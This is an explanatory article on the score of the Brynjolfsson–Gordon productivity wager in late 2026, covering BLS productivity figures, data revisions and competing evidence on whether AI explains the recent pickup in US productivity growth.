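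## The wager's score in late 2026 and how much of it AI explains

Brynjolfsson is ahead. According to the November 5 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew by 2.2% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That is 0.4 percentage points above the wager's threshold, 0.7 points above the rate for 2007–2019, and equal to the average since 1947.

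The growth was very uneven. The table sets productivity at the end of 2019 to 100 and compares it with steady growth of 1.8% a year. The figures come from working backwards through rounded growth rates, so they could be off by about half a point.

| Period | Productivity | Steady 1.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 average | 103.9 | 101.1 |
| 2021 average | 106.1 | 102.9 |
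| 2022 average | 104.5 | 104.8 |
| 2023 average | 106.6 | 106.7 |
| 2024 average | 110.0 | 108.6 |
| 2025 average | 112.5 | 110.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 115.8 | 112.8 |

The jump in 2020 was mostly an illusion. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Syverson attributes it to changes in who was working and in how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. Lockdowns cost many restaurant, hotel and shop workers their jobs, and these workers produce less per hour than average. Suppose 50 restaurant workers each produce $30 an hour and 50 office workers each produce $90, for an average of $60. If 20 of the restaurant workers lose their jobs, the average for the remaining 80 people rises 12.5%, to $67.50, although each of them produces the same amount per hour as before. The average falls back when the 20 return.

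Productivity did fall back in 2022. By an early estimate, it was 2.4% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, the largest such decline in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1948. For the full year, the bureau reported the largest annual decline since 1974. The wager was then too close to call and remained so through 2023. Brynjolfsson has built his present lead since the start of 2024.

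The pandemic's ups and downs have little effect on the score now, because it is measured from before the layoffs to well after the rehiring. The growth since 2022 is also more than a recovery from a bad year, since productivity in 2022 was about where it would have been if it had grown 1.5% a year since 2019.

### What Gordon would need

Ten years of growth at 1.8% would raise productivity by 19.5%. It has already risen by about 15.8%, so it needs to rise another 3.2% in the remaining three and a quarter years. Gordon wins only if growth averages less than about 1.0% a year over that period.

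If growth returned to its 2007–2019 rate of 1.5%, the ten-year average would be 1.97%. If growth were 1.1%, the figure Gordon uses for the 2010s, the average would be 1.84%, and he would still narrowly lose.

Kelly Services relays that Gordon conceded the wager in May 2026. To win at that point, he needed growth below about 1.3% for the rest of the decade, but his own 2014 forecast works out at about 1.65% for this sector. He could therefore concede without changing his mind about AI.

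Gordon could still win. Annual average productivity grew by only 0.9% a year from 2020 to 2023. But that period started from an inflated level in 2020, and another period of such slow growth would probably require a slump, such as a recession in which firms keep staff they have no work for.

In early August 2026, only 14 forecasters on Metaculus had weighed in, and they gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning the wager. That figure looks low now because the November release improved his position.

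Most other readings of the wager's wording also favor Brynjolfsson. One reading measures growth from the level in the first quarter of 2020 instead of the quarter before. If the two levels were about the same, growth so far is 2.3% a year, and Gordon needs growth of less than about 0.8% a year from here to win. For each 1% that the first-quarter level was higher, growth so far would be about 0.15 points a year lower. Using a simple average of the quarterly rates would also help Brynjolfsson, because it overstates compound growth.

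Gordon is ahead only if one compares annual averages starting with 2020, because that year's average already includes the jump. Measured this way, growth was 1.6% a year up to 2025, and Brynjolfsson would need about 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 to win. This is a poor way to score the wager because the prediction is stated in quarters, but it shows how charts of the decade that start in the middle of the pandemic can mislead.

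Gordon has a better case on living standards, which were the subject of his TED talk. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1% but hourly pay rose only 1.0% after inflation. Workers' share of the sector's output was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is close to what he meant by the inequality headwind.

### How far revisions move the score

The score changed several times during the year before November, partly because new quarters came in and partly because the BLS revised old ones.

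| Release | Latest quarter covered | Score (% a year) | Annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Third of 2025 | 2.0 | – |
| March 5, 2026 | Fourth of 2025 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| June 4, 2026 | First of 2026 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| August 6, 2026 | Second of 2026 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| November 5, 2026 | Third of 2026 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Productivity estimates change when statisticians revise output or hours. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. It left its output estimates for those quarters unchanged, so its productivity estimates rose. The November revision came mainly from output, after the Commerce Department's annual update, and raised estimated productivity growth from 3.0% to 3.2% for 2024 and from 2.1% to 2.3% for 2025.

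Single quarters are much less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later it cut the figure to 1.8%, Moran (2026) reported in *Productivity Growth* for the data firm Haver Analytics. The estimate was down to 1.6% by June and is now 1.2%. Moran, a former chief economist at the brokerage Daiwa, thinks even four-quarter averages are volatile and that stable patterns only start to appear over eight quarters. Growth over the eight quarters to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.3% a year.

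The BLS will publish its next revision on December 8, 2026, but it is unlikely to change the score much. The first estimate for the third quarter was an annualized 3.6%, or about 0.9% for the quarter. Even if the BLS cut that to zero, the score would still be about 2.1%.

### Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase"

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the productivity gains from AI had become visible. According to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, he first noted that the government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Early estimates still had GDP growing at an annualized 3.7% in the fourth quarter, and more output from hardly any more workers means higher productivity. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He wrote that the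 US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

The estimate was somewhat too high. The BLS now puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3% by annual averages, or 2.4% from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. The main shortfall was in output, which grew at an annualized rate of only 1.0% in the nonfarm business sector in the fourth quarter, far below the early estimate for GDP.

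Productivity growth of 2.3% is still well above 1.4%, so he was right that it had picked up. But productivity had grown faster in 2024, by 3.2%, so growth slowed in the year the harvest would have begun. A harvest starting in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with an MIT study from that year. According to Kelly Services, 95% of businesses in the study reported no measurable return on their AI investments, which would fit the dip of the J-curve better than the climb.

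Brynjolfsson was more careful than the phrase suggests. He wrote that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth, and that political or monetary shocks could cancel the gains. He added that many companies still made little use of AI, while a small group had automated whole sequences of work.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that Brynjolfsson has a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded Workhelix, which helps companies adopt AI. His co-founders include Rock, who co-authored the J-curve work with him, and McAfee, who also wrote in support of his case. This is a reason to check their claims against figures from sources with less at stake. The BLS figures support most of what he wrote about the growth rate.

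The Decoder's main objection is that growth may come from the enormous spending on AI infrastructure rather than from people using AI to work better. Building a data center adds to output, but it also takes hours of work, so it raises output per hour only if that work produces more per hour than the average job. Once the data center is running, it increases the amount of equipment per hour worked, like the bakery's extra oven. Either effect would count toward the wager without showing that AI has made its users more productive.

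### Did AI cause the pickup?

By the third quarter of 2026, productivity was about 4.7% higher than if it had kept growing at 1.5% a year since 2019. How much of this AI could explain depends heavily on the forecast. Acemoglu's estimate for labor productivity, 0.1 points a year from 2024, would account for about 0.3 of the 4.7 points. Aghion and Bunel's, about 1 point a year, would account for about 2.6. Both are averages over ten years, and the effect is probably smaller in the early years, when fewer firms use AI. So even under the optimistic forecast, other causes would explain around half of the extra growth.

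Some economists have nevertheless become more confident that AI is part of the explanation. Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026 Imas added that the newest figures, after a big upward revision, did show signs of them. Imas also reported that Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, now agreed with Brynjolfsson. If Imas meant that month's BLS revision, it came entirely from lower estimates of hours worked. The revision is good evidence that productivity had grown faster than people thought, but it doesn't show why.

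The main problem with the AI explanation is timing. Syverson dates the pickup to mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. He concludes that AI was probably not the only thing that started it, though it could be contributing by now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues on the Federal Reserve Board's economics staff reviewed the evidence on investment, adoption, jobs and productivity, mostly as it stood in June 2026. They found that AI's effect on national productivity was small so far and that the pickup probably had older causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They do expect large and lasting effects later.

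The years since then don't support the AI explanation much either. Productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If generative AI were the main cause, growth should have risen as more firms adopted it, but it peaked in 2024, when fewer firms were using AI than later. Annual figures are noisy, so this evidence is not decisive.

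Syverson's alternative explanation is the burst of job changes and new businesses as the US came out of the pandemic, which coincided with the start of the pickup. People who change jobs often move to work that suits them better, and new firms can take business from less efficient ones. If this explanation is right, Brynjolfsson can take some credit for expecting a boost from the pandemic, but the pickup would have little to do with AI.

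Rock suggests another answer to the timing problem in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*: the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and generative AI is still too young. This would fit a pickup that began before generative AI, so the Federal Reserve economists' dating doesn't rule it out. It would also fit the delays that Brynjolfsson found with computers. But Rock offers no measurement there, and his work with Brynjolfsson and Syverson had found only small effects from AI up to 2017. Firms would have had to invest heavily in machine learning over the next few years for it to explain much of a pickup that began in 2022.

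### Evidence from industries

A more direct test is whether productivity sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked, which gives its contribution to national growth. For example, a sector with 10% of hours whose growth rises from 1% to 3% raises national growth by 0.2 percentage points. He then compared the change in each sector's contribution between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its companies that had adopted AI, according to a 2025 Census Bureau survey.

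Sectors with more AI tended to speed up more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which sped up a lot with little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that leaving it out puts him on "thin statistical ice". Retail is also evidence that a large sector can speed up for reasons other than AI.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The growth figures start three years before ChatGPT's release, and the adoption figures are from 2025. Information, finance and professional services use AI the most, and they are also where people could most easily work from home during the pandemic. Remote work or other software could explain some of the growth that seems to come from AI.

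Two other studies of industry data reached similarly cautious results. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries with more AI had faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to the total. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but they qualify this result with an alternative model.

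Manufacturing has contributed little to the pickup. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that manufacturing productivity had grown 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 0.1% in the previous business cycle. Gordon cited weak manufacturing productivity in his argument for the wager, and he is still right about that.

The information sector, which includes software, is the best candidate for an AI effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the sector's productivity has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than the whole economy's. Ma quotes a similar argument from Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics. Brown doesn't count technology companies' first job cuts as evidence, because the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.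 But they kept cutting jobs afterward while their output boomed, and Brown concludes that AI is making a large contribution.

Programmers were among the first to use generative AI heavily, so an early effect in this sector is plausible. But Carollo and colleagues found that the firms that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth therefore comes from selling AI, and the buyers may not yet have gained much from using it.
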